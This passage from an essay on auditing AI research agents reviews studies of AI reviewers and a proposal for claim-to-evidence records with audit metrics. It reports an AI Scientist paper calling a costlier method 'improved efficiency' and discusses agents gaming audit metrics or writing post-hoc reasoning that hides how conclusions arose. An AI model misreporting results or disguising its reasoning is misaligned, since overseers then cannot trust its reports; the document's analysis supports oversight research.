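After the first three families of models had read everything, 57 defects remained that none of them had flagged. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the program's specification did not settle the right behavior. Similarly, the research question of whether a drug "works" leaves open the outcome, the patients and the length of treatment. An auditor cannot say that a conclusion answers such a question wrongly unless the plan has settled what the question means.

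These studies used no human raters. The items were small enough for a model to recalculate by hand, and the faults were wrong numbers, broken data and defective programs. But an auditor checking a conclusion drawn from forty conflicting studies has no single right answer to recalculate. Planted faults may also be easier to find than natural ones. Dong cites a test in which AI reviewers caught nearly all the flaws planted in statistical scripts but also flagged 17% to 50% of the correct scripts. In another test, from 2025, no model caught more than 21.1% of the serious errors in real scientific manuscripts, though current models would probably do better.

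### A record for every claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that even complete logs leave the auditor with too much work, because they record what an agent did but not why it drew its conclusion. In its main example, a project by an earlier version of The AI Scientist was supposed to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. The new method was more accurate but needed 23% more computation and took 18% longer. The system's paper still described this as improved efficiency. Independent evaluators spent hours going through code and logs to reconstruct what had happened.

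The proposed remedy is a record that links each claim to its evidence. Its entries are source excerpts, reasoning steps and final claims. Each link marks one entry as supporting, contradicting, refining or being a prerequisite for another. Each supporting link also has a strength between 0 and 1. The agent builds the record while it works, and the system can keep inadequately supported claims out of the report.

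The proposal includes four measures of how easy a report is to audit.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of claims with a complete path back to their sources |
| Soundness | Share of citations in which the source implies the claim |
| Contradiction transparency | Share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses |
| Audit effort | Average time an expert needs to verify a claim |

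With such a record, an auditor could work backward from the conclusion. In the efficiency example, the auditor would trace the claim of improved efficiency to a step that treats higher accuracy as efficiency, and could reject that step at once. The record would also make it easy to ask which single source the conclusion depends on most.

Evidence that no gatherer retrieved would still be missing. Contradiction transparency covers only conflicts among the sources in the record, so an agent that found one conflict and disclosed it would score 100% even if ten other contrary studies were missing from the record. The proposed links also cannot show that two sources share an origin, so three reports from one informant would appear as three separate lines of support unless someone added a fifth kind of link.

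The soundness measure tests each source against the claim separately, but a conclusion drawn from forty trials usually does not follow from any one of them. A careful synthesis could therefore score low, while a report that only repeated its sources would score high. Training agents on this measure would reward them for avoiding synthesis. Audit effort creates a similar incentive, because a claim with fewer recorded sources and steps takes less time to verify.

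The record also doesn't prove that the stated reasoning produced the conclusion. The model that draws the conclusion also writes the steps, and it may write plausible ones after reaching the conclusion. An auditor can still judge whether the stated reasons are good enough, which is often what matters most to the person using the report. But if an agent settled on its answer after the first search result, the stated reasons could hide that. The trace log would show the order of events, so the record should supplement the log rather than replace it.

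*From Fluent to Verifiable* is a proposal and reports no experiment. Researchers could test it with a comparison like the one by Luo and colleagues. They would give some auditors a paper and its logs, give others the claim-level record as well, and compare how many faults each group catches, how many false alarms it raises and how long it takes.
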